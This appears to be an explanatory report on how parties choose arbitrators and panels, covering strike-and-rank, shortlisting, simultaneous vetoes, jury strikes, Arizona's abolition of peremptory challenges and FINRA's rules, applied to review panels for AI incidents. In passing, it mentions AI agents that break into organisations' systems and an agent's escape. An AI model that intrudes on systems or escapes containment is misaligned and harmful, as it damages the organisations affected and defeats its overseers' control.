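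For procedures without a lottery, the proof uses a theorem that Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler published in 1978. If a two-party procedure always has an equilibrium and its equilibria are always efficient, then one party must be a dictator who always gets its favourite, which fails the minimal satisfaction test. The Paris School of Economics' plain-language account, *a theoretical procedure to resolve a conflict between two people* (2020), compares the difficulty to the prisoner's dilemma, where a better result exists for both players but neither gains by changing its choice alone. The double strike against b is an example.

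For procedures that may use a lottery, the proof compares three pairs of rankings.

| Situation | Party 1's ranking | Party 2's ranking | Who has to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, with c in the middle | a, b, c, d, e | e, d, c, b, a | c |
| Opposed, with e in the middle | c, a, e, b, d | d, b, e, a, c | e |
| Largely agreed | c, e, a, b, d | e, c, a, b, d | c and e |

In each opposed situation, only the middle candidate passes the minimal satisfaction test, so the procedure has to choose c in one and e in the other. Suppose the parties start out opposed, with c in the middle, and then change their minds until they largely agree. Each party still ranks below c everyone it ranked below c before. If neither party could get a better result than c by changing its reply before, neither can now, so c is still an equilibrium result. By the same argument, starting with e in the middle, e is also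 an equilibrium result for the final rankings. A procedure that must produce only one result for each pair of rankings can't produce both.

The words "one definite result" matter, because later theorists found a way round the proof by dropping that requirement.

### Shortlisting

Shortlisting meets both standards because one party sees the other's choice before making its own. One party picks just over half of the names, and the other chooses the winner from those. In the example, party 1 offers a, d and e, and party 2 takes a, the best of the three for both of them. Party 1 includes d and e, its two least preferred candidates, only because it knows that party 2 won't choose them.

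Party 1's best offer is its own favourite among party 2's top three candidates, plus party 2's bottom two. If the rankings are fully opposed, party 2's top three are e, d and c. Party 1 likes c best of these, so it offers a, b and c. Party 2 takes c, so the median candidate is chosen here too.

Two stages are enough to protect both parties. Only two of the five names lie outside party 2's top three, so any shortlist of three includes at least one of those top three. Party 1 can protect itself by offering its own top three. The result is also efficient, because if both parties preferred another candidate to the expected winner, party 1 would have offered a shortlist from which party 2 would pick that candidate. One stage is not enough, as proved above. De Clippel and colleagues also show that any two-stage procedure that meets both standards, whichever party starts, leads to the same winners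 as shortlisting.

De Clippel and colleagues prove that a longer procedure could not reach the result that sincere strike-and-rank would give, however many turns the parties take. They also had a practical reason to keep the procedure short, because people often reason badly through long sequences of moves. With five names, the party that starts alternating strikes has to think four moves ahead, while the party that starts shortlisting has to predict only which of three names the other party will take.

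However, the party that starts has an advantage. If party 2 picks the shortlist, it offers b, d and e and gets b. If the rules always let the developer start, reviewers would lean slightly towards developers over many cases. A coin toss prevents this by giving both parties the same chance of going first, although one party will still do better in each case. Agencies that use alternating strikes already toss a coin for this reason.

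### How students used the procedures

For the 2014 article, 158 undergraduates at New York University played 40 rounds each. Of these students, 70 used strike-and-rank and 88 used shortlisting. They had a new, randomly chosen opponent in every round. Each of the five options was worth a different amount to a player, from nothing to $1.00 in steps of 25 cents. The values changed after every ten rounds, so each student faced four pairs of rankings, including the five-candidate example. The 2012 version of the study also covers students who used alternating strikes.

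The table gives the percentage of students who played strike-and-rank sincerely, and the percentage of results under each procedure that were inefficient or failed the minimal satisfaction test.

| Rankings | Sincere in strike-and-rank | Bad results: strike-and-rank | Bad results: shortlisting | Bad results: alternating strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% | 16% |
| Five-candidate example | 43% | 9% | 3% | 17% |
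| Opposed on the top three, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| Partly opposed (a, b, c, d, e against e, c, a, b, d) | 26% | 21% | 10% | 17% |

At most half of the students were sincere, and some of those may have been sincere because they thought it was the cleverest reply. Most of the others chose deliberately. In the five-candidate example, 69% of the insincere students gave the best reply to a sincere opponent. They expected the other player to be naive, and when both players expect this, they end up striking each other's favourites.

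Shortlisting had fewer bad results than strike-and-rank for all four pairs of rankings, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the pair with a shared second choice. Practice helped students play strike-and-rank when their rankings were fully opposed. Bad results fell from 41% when this pair came early in a session to 11% when it came late. Practice did not help with the other pairs, and in the five-candidate example inefficient results rose from 6% to 12%. This is a problem for panels in which experienced lawyers do the striking, since a lawyer who knows the rules well still does not know what the other side will write.

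Shortlisting raised earnings only slightly, though. In the five-candidate example, two players could earn at most $1.75 between them, and they averaged $1.67 with strike-and-rank and $1.72 with shortlisting. On this evidence, an institution that already uses strike-and-rank successfully has no urgent reason to abandon it.

Shortlisting did hardly better than strike-and-rank when party 1 ranked the options a, b, c, d, e and party 2 ranked them c, b, a, d, e. A selfish party 1 leaves out b, the obvious compromise, and shortlists a, d and e. Party 2 should then take a, its third choice. But de Clippel and colleagues found that 19% of the students who received such a shortlist chose d or e, which cost both players money. Many of those who went first seem to have expected something like this, since 42% included b.

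Hardly anyone retaliated in the five-candidate example, where the player who starts makes almost the same offer. De Clippel and colleagues attribute this to people judging an offer by what else the other player could have done. There, party 1 can only choose between its own favourite and its opponent's, so nobody thinks it greedy for choosing its own. With a shared second choice on the list, party 1 seems greedy because it passed up a fair option.

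The same feelings may explain why alternating strikes did so badly in the five-candidate example. The correct first move is to strike the opponent's favourite, but a third of those who went first didn't. When they did, the opponent retaliated by striking the first player's favourite in 18% of cases, although this left both players with a worse candidate.

Alternating offers largely avoided the problem. In this procedure, one party proposes a name and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejected name leaves the list, and the party that rejected it makes the next proposal. In the five-candidate example, only 5% of results were bad. Rejecting a proposal has the same effect as striking a name, but students seem to have taken it less personally. For the partly opposed rankings, however, alternating offers failed in 19% of cases and shortlisting in 10%, so neither procedure was always better.

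A developer and an evaluator whose relations have broken down might retaliate more than students playing for a dollar. They might also retaliate less, because lawyers would make the choices and the stakes would be higher. De Clippel and colleagues expect retaliation to matter less in those conditions, and they suggest testing this with arbitration lawyers and much larger sums. As of 2014, they knew of no agency that used shortlisting.

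### Real strikes in New Jersey

Real arbitration cases can show whether parties behave like the students. From 1985 to 1996, New Jersey's Public Employment Relations Commission used strike-and-rank for disputes between public employers and unions. It sent both sides the same seven names, and each side struck three and ranked the other four. De Clippel and colleagues had complete records of 750 cases.

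Unions and employers struck at least one of the same names in 87% of cases. They shared one strike in 50% of cases, two in 34% and all three in 3%. This counts against the idea that they had opposite preferences, because then they should never have struck the same person. But it doesn't show that they agreed about who was unfit, because the strikes of one side were almost unrelated to those of the other. The overlap was very close to what chance would produce. If each side had struck three of the seven names at random, they would have shared at least one strike in 89% of cases, with one in common in 51%, two in 34% and three in 3%.

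To look for tactical play, de Clippel and colleagues found 249 instances in which the same employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two separate cases. They used only instances where neither arbitrator had served in either case or in any case in between. An employer with no new experience of the two should rank them in the same order both times, but in about a third of the instances the employer reversed the order.

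The reversals are weaker evidence of tactical ranking than they look, because they would also appear if nobody in New Jersey had ranked tactically. An employer could have heard about an arbitrator from a neighbouring town, or wanted a different kind of person for a dispute about pensions than for one about shifts. It might also have had no preference between the two arbitrators and ordered them carelessly.

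David Bloom and Christopher Cavanagh had reached the opposite conclusion in 1986, using data on New Jersey cases from 1980. They estimated what each side valued in an arbitrator and found, for instance, that employers ranked economists higher than unions did. To test whether the parties ranked tactically, they repeated the estimates using only each side's first choice, assuming that even a tactical party puts its real favourite first. The estimates hardly changed, so they saw no evidence of tactical ranking.

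De Clippel and colleagues reject that assumption. A party that expects the other side to strike its favourite gains nothing by ranking that person first, and may do better to rank someone first who can survive the strikes. In their experiment, a substantial share of the players did this when their favourite was their opponent's last choice. Their objection removes the grounds for Bloom and Cavanagh's conclusion, but it doesn't prove the opposite. The laboratory results are much better evidence of tactical play than anything from New Jersey, because the researchers knew what the players really wanted only in the laboratory.

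After 1996, New Jersey stopped asking the parties to rank anyone, and a computer picked an arbitrator at random from the approved list.

### Striking at the same time, with a lottery for the rest

*A solution to the two-person implementation problem* (Laslier, Nunez and Sanver, 2020) proposes a procedure that the proof does not cover, because the procedure can have several equilibria with different winners. Each party secretly strikes a set number of names instead of ranking them, and a lottery picks the winner from the names left. Every equilibrium is efficient. If each party may strike two of five names, the winner in equilibrium also passes the minimal satisfaction test.

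The lottery discourages wasted strikes. When both parties strike the same person, an extra name stays in the draw, and each party would rather have struck that name. In equilibrium, therefore, the parties never strike the same candidate, so only one name is left and no draw is needed. In the five-candidate example, one equilibrium has party 1 striking b and c while party 2 strikes d and e, which leaves a. In another, party 2 strikes a and d while party 1 strikes c and e, which leaves b.

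But the theory does not explain how the parties would know which equilibrium they are in. If both strike sincerely, they both remove d and e, and c has a one-in-three chance of winning. If each strikes e and the other's favourite, the lottery is between c and d, a worse result than the same strikes produce under strike-and-rank. The New Jersey parties' strikes overlapped in 87% of cases, though they used a different procedure that penalised overlap less. Two strangers are unlikely to divide the strikes perfectly on their first attempt.

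An AI incident may have more than two parties. *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes* (Kirneva and Núñez, 2021) extends the procedure to three or more. The total number of strikes is one less than the number of names, so four parties with two strikes each would need a list of nine. Each party's best reply is to strike the people it likes least among those whom nobody else has struck. Once again no two parties strike the same person in equilibrium, and the winner is efficient.

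In one of their examples, three parties with one strike each choose from four candidates. The first party ranks the candidates a, b, d, c; the second ranks them c, a, d, b; and the third ranks them b, c, d, a. Each party strikes its last choice, which removes a, b and c, so the seat goes to d, whom every party ranks third. Strikes favor candidates who offend nobody, which puts reviewers with a record of blunt findings at a disadvantage because they will usually have offended someone.

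Kirneva and Núñez also prove that no group of parties can gain from a secret deal that its members would have no reason to break. This gives limited protection against collusion, because even without a deal a group can keep out candidates its members all dislike. If the members have enough strikes between them to remove the candidates they all like least, none of those candidates wins in equilibrium. Suppose that four of the nine candidates are strict about security, and that both the developer and the harmed organisation like those four least. With two strikes each, they can remove all four. The regulator can't save any of them, because a strike can only remove a candidate.

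Small changes to the rules can also undo the guarantee of efficiency. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) examines a related procedure for large numbers of voters, in which a candidate can tie for first place even if every voter prefers some other candidate. The paper proposes a correction that removes such candidates.

### When the parties don't know each other's rankings

All these results assume that each party knows how the other ranks the candidates. De Clippel and colleagues defend this assumption for labour arbitration, where a union and an employer may have dealt with each other for years and the agency sends both sides the same detailed CVs. The assumption is much less plausible for the first few AI panels. A developer and an organisation its agents have broken into may never have dealt with each other, and few candidates will have a record of past findings to judge them by.

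Strike-and-rank might work well for parties who are new to each other and get worse as they learn each other's preferences. In an unpublished paper that de Clippel and colleagues discuss, Bloom and Cavanagh showed that if each party thinks every possible ranking by the other is equally likely, sincere play is an efficient equilibrium of both strike-and-rank and alternating strikes. A party with no idea whom the other side will strike can't rely on it to remove a bad candidate. The result does not cover a dispute in which only one party is well informed.

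Under shortlisting, a party needs less of this knowledge to avoid a bad outcome. Even if it knows nothing about the other party, it can offer its own top three and be sure of getting someone it ranks third or better. It might lose the advantage of going first, but it can't end up with its last choice, which can happen to both parties under strike-and-rank if they guess wrongly.

The results for two parties also concern a single seat, while a review panel usually has three or five. A party choosing a whole panel may care about the combination of members, and may accept a strict engineer more readily if the other two members are lenient. Cohen and colleagues propose a procedure for several seats that is the same as shortlisting when there is only one seat.

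Parties normally choose from one list for one dispute. Afacan, Anbarci and Kibris (2025), in *Arbiter assignment*, suggest there could be gains from collecting new disputes and assigning arbitrators to all of them together. A central office could then avoid assigning a widely acceptable arbitrator to a case that several other arbitrators could have taken. Batching might suit disputed evaluations, if they become common, but serious incidents are too urgent to wait for other cases.

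### Efficient for the parties

In all of this work, an efficient result is one that suits the people striking names. This measure makes sense for a pay dispute, where the employer and the union have to live with the arbitrator's decision. But an AI incident can also affect people who have no chance to strike names, including users, other companies and people who have never heard of the developer.

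Suppose that in the five-candidate example a and b are able reviewers who keep their reports short and polite, while c insists on reading every log and naming the managers who ignored a warning. Both parties might well prefer a and b. The economists would count the choice of c as a failure, and shortlisting would score well partly because it prevents that choice. But the public might want c. Strike-and-rank could then serve the public better, though only because the parties' tactics against each other had led to a reviewer they both liked less.

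Shared preferences can be legitimate. Arbitrators differ in their fees, expertise and speed, and both parties may avoid someone who is slow or not competent to decide the case. The public would usually agree with them. But under all of these procedures, a strike against an incompetent candidate counts the same as a strike against a thorough one.

The most direct protection is to decide who goes on the list before any party sees it. If a neutral body would accept any of the five people listed, the parties can do only limited harm by choosing among them, and the body can let them use whichever procedure they find most acceptable. If only one of the five would conduct a thorough review, two parties who both want to avoid that person can do so under every procedure described here.

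## Striking when a panel has several seats

The parties can also use strikes to select a whole panel at once. *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (Zeisel and Diamond, 1978) traces this method to a Roman law of 104 BC, relying on an 1852 history of the jury. In capital cases, the accuser and the accused each proposed 100 jurors and struck 50 from the other's list, and the remaining 100 tried the case. In 7 BC the emperor Augustus issued different rules for Cyrene, a city on the Libyan coast, where the list had 50 names, half Greek and half Roman. The prosecutor could strike one person from each group, and the accused could strike three people, but not all from the same group.

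England later used strikes to form special juries, which heard cases that a party thought unsuitable for an ordinary jury. An official listed 48 names, each side struck 12, and the jury came from the remaining 24. In *The Elements of the Art of Packing* (1821), Jeremy Bentham charged that officials packed the list before anyone could strike a name.

Packing the list would have worked very well. Suppose the Crown prosecutes a publisher, and 36 of the 48 people on the list favour the Crown. The publisher strikes 12 of them. The Crown strikes the 12 who don't favour it, and all 24 people left are on its side. The same thing can happen with a short list for an AI review panel. If each party may strike two of seven names to fill three seats, a party with four sympathetic names on the list is sure of a majority, and a party with five gets every seat.

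### Seeing all the candidates, or one at a time

To form a struck panel of three, a neutral official draws seven names from the pool and replaces anyone with a conflict of interest. Both parties see all seven candidates and can question them. Each party then strikes two, and the remaining three form the panel.

If the parties want opposite things, neither needs tactics. Each strikes the two candidates it expects to be worst for it, and it makes no difference whether they strike together or in turn. But if both dislike some of the same people, a tactical strike can help the party that makes it, as it can when there is only one seat.

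With strike-and-replace, the official presents one candidate at a time. A candidate whom neither party strikes takes a seat and keeps it. If a party strikes the candidate, it uses up one of its strikes and the official presents the next name. This continues until every seat is full. A party that has run out of strikes must accept whoever comes next, so each party has to decide whether a mildly unwelcome candidate is worth a strike when someone worse may follow. Some courts present small groups instead of single candidates, but the lawyers still don't know who would replace the people they strike.

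Lawyers choosing a jury usually know nothing about the next person in line, but a developer facing a published pool of thirty specialists could study all of them in advance and work out how many bad candidates were still to come. Strike-and-replace would therefore involve less uncertainty than it does with juries. Like alternating strikes, it would also let a party delay the process at every name.

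### Extreme jurors and minority jurors

Andrea Moro and Martin Van der Linden compare the two procedures in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*. In their model, each candidate has some probability of voting to convict, which both sides learn by questioning the candidate. The verdict has to be unanimous, so the prosecution wants to maximise the product of the jurors' probabilities and the defence wants to minimise it. Some candidates belong to a minority that the parties expect to vote differently from everyone else.

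The simplest example has one seat and one strike for each side. A tenth of the pool belongs to a minority whose members are all less likely to convict than anyone in the majority. A random draw gives the seat to a minority member 10% of the time. Under the struck procedure, the lawyers see three candidates and strike the most and least likely to convict, so the middle one gets the seat. That person is from the minority only if at least two of the three are, which happens about 3% of the time. Under strike-and-replace the figure is higher, at 6.6%, because the prosecution sometimes uses its strike on a majority candidate who seems rather lenient and then can't remove a minority candidate who comes next.

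Moro and Van der Linden simulated 50,000 selections of a 12-person jury for each setting, with six strikes a side. They counted jurors as extreme if they came from the tenth of the pool least likely to convict. Over 70% of randomly drawn juries had at least one extreme juror, compared with 27% to 29% under strike-and-replace and less than 1% under the struck procedure.

The struck procedure does so well because the prosecution sees all 24 people before striking anyone, so it can use its strikes on the worst candidates. An extreme juror gets a seat only if at least seven of the 24 are extreme. With strike-and-replace, even a lone extreme juror may get a seat if that person appears after the prosecution has run out of strikes.

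The same advantage makes the struck procedure worse for minorities whose views lie at one end of the range. The table shows the share of simulated juries that include at least one member of a minority that makes up 10% of the pool.

| Expected difference between the groups | Random draw | Strike-and-replace | Struck procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 72% | 17% | 2% |
| Moderate | 72% | 47% | 38% |
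| Mild | 72% | 67% | 64% |

When the groups differ only mildly, the choice of procedure hardly matters to the minority. A minority whose members all hold fairly moderate views can do better under the struck procedure. But when the groups differ sharply, both procedures keep most minority members out, and the struck procedure keeps out nearly all of them. Some American judges prefer strike-and-replace because they think lawyers find it harder to strike by race when they can't see who will replace the people they remove.

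Extra strikes involve a similar trade-off. Under both procedures, they remove more of the extreme jurors but leave fewer minority members. But the struck procedure needs fewer strikes to keep extreme jurors out. In one set of simulations, Moro and Van der Linden tried every allowance from two to 18 strikes a side. Each time, a struck jury with a smaller allowance did better than strike-and-replace at both excluding extreme jurors and keeping minority members. An institution that wants struck panels can therefore keep the number of strikes low.

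Strike-and-replace can do worse than a lottery at keeping out extreme candidates. If three-quarters of the pool would almost never convict, and each side has one strike for one seat, the prosecution will probably use its strike on the first candidate. Only the defence can then strike, and it will accept another candidate who would almost never convict. Moro and Van der Linden found this only with very lopsided pools. They also prove that the struck procedure always beats a random draw at keeping out the most extreme candidates.

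### A panel of three

Suppose three panel members are drawn at random from a large pool. A fifth of the pool is very strict about how developers contain their AI agents, and both parties know who these people are. Without strikes, the chance that all three members come from the other four-fifths is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the panel includes at least one strict member 48.8% of the time.

Suppose the official draws seven names and each party strikes two. The developer will strike up to two strict candidates, so a strict candidate gets a seat only if the seven include at least three.

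| Strict candidates among the seven | Probability | Strict members on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | None |
| One | 36.7% | None |
| Two | 27.5% | None |
| Three or more | 14.8% | At least one |

The strikes cut the chance of having at least one strict member from about 49% to about 15%, and the chance of a strict majority from 10.4% to 3.3%. With a pool of only thirty people, six of them strict, the chance of at least one strict member falls from 50% to 12%.

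Striking leaves fewer extreme members on a panel, but it can make a one-sided panel more likely. Suppose half the pool leans at least slightly towards strictness and half towards leniency. Three members drawn at random all lean the same way 25% of the time. With a struck panel, a formula from Moro and Van der Linden gives 45%. If five of the seven candidates are lenient, the developer strikes both strict ones, the other party strikes the two most lenient, and the three left all lean towards the developer. Such a panel might reach much the same finding as a mixed one, but it would have nobody to argue the other side.

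A more serious drawback for a technical panel is that the strictest of the seven candidates never gets a seat, however good her reasons. She may be the only one who has investigated an agent's escape, and her strictness may come from what she found. If most people in the pool shared her view, several of them would remain after the strikes, but strikes can easily remove an uncommon view even if it is correct.

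A larger panel helps a little. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), a study of 277 civil trials, found that jury size had a substantial effect on minority representation, while the two sides' strikes cancelled each other out. If the AI panel had five members, left from nine names after each side struck two, the chance of at least one strict member would rise from 15% to 26%.

Reserving a seat protects expertise more reliably. The official could draw three people who have investigated agent failures and let each party strike one. The developer could still remove the strictest, but someone with that experience would always be on the panel. Like the limit on strikes at Cyrene, this lets the parties influence who represents a group but not exclude the group.

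### How well lawyers spot hostile jurors

All these calculations assume that the parties can tell how candidates lean. The usual defence of peremptory challenges, as Roger Allan Ford describes it, is that each side removes the jurors most biased against it, which leaves a moderate group in the middle. This also depends on lawyers being able to tell how jurors lean. If they strike the wrong people, the result is closer to a random draw.

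Zeisel and Diamond tested lawyers' judgement in 12 criminal trials at a federal court in Illinois. They asked the people whom the lawyers had struck to stay, watch the trial and vote on it. Almost 90% of those the court invited agreed. This allowed them to estimate the first vote of the jury that would have sat without any strikes. They then estimated that jury's likely verdict, using earlier research on how first votes relate to verdicts.

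They also scored each lawyer. A score of +100 meant that the lawyer had removed as many hostile jurors as the strikes allowed, −100 meant the worst possible choices, and zero meant that the strikes had left the balance of the candidates unchanged. Prosecutors averaged −0.5 and defence lawyers +17, so on average the prosecutors did about as well as if they had struck at random. But individual scores ranged from −61 to +62 for prosecutors and from −62 to +48 for defence lawyers.

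The strikes made little difference in seven trials. In the other five, they lowered the estimated chance of conviction by at least 13 percentage points. The largest change came in the trial of a politician accused of extortion and tax evasion. The jury without strikes would have had an 84% chance of convicting him. The real jury's first vote implied a 12% chance, and that jury acquitted him. The prosecutor in that case had scored −61 and the defence lawyer +19. Strikes can cancel out over hundreds of trials and still decide one in which one lawyer chooses much better than the other.

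The judges would have convicted in all five of these cases. In the three with the largest changes, they considered the acquittal without merit. Strikes can't explain all of this disagreement, because in two of those three cases the jury chosen without strikes would probably have acquitted too.

Twelve trials are too few to give reliable averages, and Zeisel and Diamond had to estimate some of the votes. The people who stayed also knew that their votes would not send anyone to prison. A separate group, drawn at random from the remaining candidates, voted to convict much more often than the real and struck jurors combined (80% versus 64%). The struck jurors voted much like the real ones, which is some evidence that they approached the task in the same way.

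*Down to the Last Strike*, by Scott Kostyshak and Neel Sukhatme, suggests that lawyers notice something useful about jurors. They reason that a lawyer who has used every strike has probably drawn an unfavourable group of candidates. Defendants with such a draw were more likely to be convicted, and for Black defendants the increase was about 19 percentage points. If lawyers' impressions of jurors were worthless, running out of strikes should have been only weakly related to the verdict.

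Parties to an AI review would probably choose more accurately than either group of lawyers. In the Illinois trials, the lawyers knew little more about a juror than their job, address, family and answers to a few questions from the judge. A developer could read a specialist's papers, public statements and earlier reports. Its strikes would then work more as the model predicts, removing both biased candidates and well-informed critics.

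### What happened when courts abolished strikes

England abolished peremptory challenges in 1988, but it is a poor place to study the effects of abolition. Zeisel and Diamond reported in 1978 that English lawyers almost never challenged jurors. If that was still true in 1988, abolition can't have changed many juries.

Canada abolished jury strikes after the trial of Gerald Stanley, a white farmer who shot and killed Colten Boushie, a 22-year-old Indigenous man, in 2016. The defence struck five Indigenous people from the final jury panel, and an all-white jury acquitted Stanley. The government introduced the bill two months later, according to *A Bandage on a Broken System* (Keast-O'Donovan, 2022). The change took effect in September 2019.

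Canadian defence lawyers disagreed about whether abolishing peremptory strikes would benefit minorities. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, one said that he and his colleagues used strikes all the time to make juries more diverse. CBA Alberta's *abolishing peremptory challenges* counters with the Stanley case, in which the defence used its strikes to make the jury less diverse. Both accounts can be true, because lawyers can use strikes for either purpose.

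The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the abolition of peremptory challenges. Canadian Lawyer's *Criminal Code amendments to jury selection process are constitutional* quotes Dirk Derstine, a lawyer in the case, who expected challenges for cause to become stronger as a result. If parties can't strike panel members, the neutral official's decisions about bias matter more.

The best evidence comes from Arizona, which on 1 January 2022 became the first American state to end peremptory challenges. It kept challenges for cause, but changed how courts question jurors at the same time. Lawyers got more time to ask questions, and most judges began using written questionnaires specific to the case. The new rules also discouraged judges from coaxing doubtful jurors into promising to be fair.

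*Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared trials before and after the change in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live.

| Measure | Before | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
| Criminal charges ending in conviction, of those a jury decided | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to select a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
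| Prospective jurors needed for each juror seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The figures for time and prospective jurors before the change cover 2018 and 2019, while the other earlier figures cover only 2019. The figures don't support critics' prediction that biased jurors would stay on, cause deadlocks and push up convictions. The number of people of colour on criminal juries rose by 6% and the number of Hispanic jurors by 15%. On civil juries, the number of people of colour rose by 15%, but the number of Hispanic jurors fell by 4%.

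Paul McMurdie, the lead author and a judge, co-wrote the petition that led to the abolition of strikes, so he had a stake in its success. McMurdie and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes, including the pandemic, the new questionnaires and higher pay for jurors from September 2022. A simple comparison of two periods can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of ending strikes.

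*The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024) uses a stronger method, comparing Maricopa County with New Mexico, which kept strikes. The gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants shrank by about 13 percentage points in Maricopa County relative to New Mexico. The gap did not change in trials that a judge decided without a jury. Halper and Kashner also found no change in which defendants chose to go to trial rather than plead guilty.

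Their working paper has limits too. They inferred defendants' ethnicity from surnames and had no information about the jurors. They also had to assume that any change in the strength of cases reaching trial was the same for Hispanic and other defendants. Still, the result suggests that strikes may affect verdicts even when the two sides' strikes offset each other's effect on the racial make-up of juries, perhaps by changing who sits in ways that a count by race does not show.

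Neither Arizona study can show whether juries now reach the right verdict more often. The studies show that a large court system can manage without strikes if it questions candidates carefully and removes biased ones for cause. An AI panel could do the same by having a neutral official check candidates' written declarations of past work and financial interests. Doing without strikes would be harder if the parties refused to cooperate with a panel they had no hand in choosing. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, surveyed 195 people who work in the state's legal system and found that judges and lawyers differed significantly in their support for the ban. So the views of the people who run a procedure may not reliably predict whether the parties will accept it.

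### When each party names a member

Many arbitration panels let each side name one member and add a neutral chair. This can seat the extreme candidates that strikes would remove. Suppose there are seven candidates, numbered from 1, the most lenient, to 7, the strictest. If each party strikes two, the panel consists of 3, 4 and 5. If each party names its favourite instead, 1 and 7 get seats. If the parties then choose the chair by striking names from the other five, they end up with 4, because their preferences are opposed.

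Number 4 is the middle member of both panels and would probably have the deciding vote on a yes-or-no question, but the discussion could be very different. Number 7 may be the well-informed critic whom a struck panel always excludes. As a named member, she can question the developer's account, insist on seeing particular logs, and write a dissent if the other two ignore her. But she gets a seat only if a party wants a strict reviewer, and neither party will name her if both would rather keep the inquiry short.

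Members named by a party may lean towards it for two reasons. The party will look for someone who already agrees with it, and the person it names may then feel some loyalty to it. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), by Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev, reports an experiment that tested for the effect of loyalty among arbitration professionals. The researchers gave participants an invented dispute and randomly varied which side had supposedly appointed them. Participants tended to favour that side. Because the assignment was random, the result can't come from parties choosing people who were already sympathetic.

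A possible remedy is blind appointment, which conceals who named whom. Each party sends its choice to a neutral administrator, who writes to both appointees in the same words and tells neither which party chose them. The parties may not contact the appointees before the report is finished. In Zeisel and Diamond's experiment, the lawyers similarly handed their strikes to the judge on separate sheets, and the judge read out the names without revealing which side had struck them, so that nobody would vote against a side out of resentment.

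Blind appointment can weaken panel members' loyalty to the party that named them, but it doesn't stop a party from naming someone who already agrees with it. It would also be hard to hide who named whom in a field as small as AI safety. A specialist who has spent years criticising a developer could easily guess that the developer had not named her. Blind appointment works better for people without a public record on the question, but a party that wants a dependable ally has the least reason to name them.

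The chair matters most when the two named members disagree. A developer that can't control whom the other side names has good reason to focus on the chair, and it can block the panel by refusing every candidate for that seat. If it gets a sympathetic chair, it has two of the three votes, counting its own member.

When more than two parties each name a member, the panel can be unbalanced. If the developer and the harmed organisation both want lenient reviewers, their two choices will outnumber the regulator's, and a neutral chair who sided with the regulator's choice could only produce a tie. Giving the developer and the harmed organisation one shared choice would prevent this, but someone would first have to establish that they wanted the same thing, which they would have good reason to deny.

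## What repeat parties know, and how strikes change the pool

Equal numbers of strikes give two parties equal power only if both know whom to strike. A large AI developer could go through many reviews and keep notes on how each reviewer decided, while a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged may need a panel only once.

Suppose seven candidates for one seat are numbered from 1, the most lenient towards developers, to 7, the strictest. Each party strikes the same number of names, and a lottery picks one of those left. If both parties know how the candidates lean, the developer strikes the strictest and the other party strikes the most lenient. If only the developer knows, it still strikes the strictest, but the other party strikes at random.

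| Strikes per party | Both informed: possible winners | Average | Only the developer informed: possible winners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 7 | 4 | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| One | 2 to 6 | 4 | 1 to 6 | 3.5 |
| Two | 3 to 5 | 4 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Three | 4 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |

Extra strikes bring the result closer to the middle when both parties are informed. When only the developer is informed, each extra strike moves the average half a step in its favour.

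### How investors and brokers choose arbitrators

The best evidence on this problem comes from American investors' disputes with their financial advisers. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studies roughly 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. Nearly all brokerage contracts require arbitration, which is run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Brokerage firms go through arbitration repeatedly, while most investors do so once.

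FINRA has about 8,100 arbitrators on its roster, according to its rule proposal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (FINRA, 2026). Large claims normally go to a panel of three. A computer draws three lists at random from the arbitrators for the hearing location, leaving out anyone with a known conflict of interest.

| List | Names | Strikes for each separately represented party |
|---|---|---|
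| Public arbitrators qualified to chair | 10 | 4 |
| Public arbitrators | 15 | 6 |
| Non-public arbitrators, who have ties to the financial industry | 10 | All 10 |

FINRA fills one seat from each list by strike-and-rank, appointing the highest-ranked person available. If a party strikes all ten industry arbitrators, another public arbitrator takes the third seat. Even an investor who knows nothing about the individual candidates can use this rule, because the lists show who has ties to the industry.

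FINRA's rule for three-arbitrator panels, *12403. Cases with Three Arbitrators*, gives a party 20 days to return its lists. If the party misses the deadline, FINRA proceeds as though it had no strikes or preferences, so a party can't block a panel by not responding. If too few names remain after the strikes, the computer picks someone at random, and the parties can challenge that person only for cause. These random appointments, including some to replace arbitrators who had left, made up only 342 of 30,395 appointments in cases filed and closed between 2020 and 2025.

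Because FINRA counts strikes by party, one side can have more than the other. If a brokerage firm and its adviser have separate lawyers, together they could strike eight of the ten possible chairs, while the investor could strike four. FINRA acknowledges that this may give the larger side more influence. In an AI incident, a developer and the cloud company hosting its model could gain the same advantage unless the rules gave each side a single set of strikes.

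The parties' powers have changed several times. Egan and colleagues note that the regulator actively helped choose arbitrators in the 1990s and early 2000s. FINRA's *Notice to Members 98-90* (1998) introduced software to generate lists neutrally for the parties to rank. Parties could strike as many names as they liked until 2007, when FINRA limited them to four per list. Investors gained the option of an all-public panel in 2011, and FINRA extended it to every party in customer cases in 2013. In 2017 FINRA lengthened the public list from 10 names to 15 and raised the number of strikes allowed on it from four to six.

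The latest change, in January 2026, corrected an imbalance in the draw. Arbitrators qualified to chair used to have two chances of appearing on a list, while other public arbitrators had one. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-16* (2025) explains that the computer now enters those other arbitrators' names twice when it draws the public list.

### Measuring how arbitrators lean

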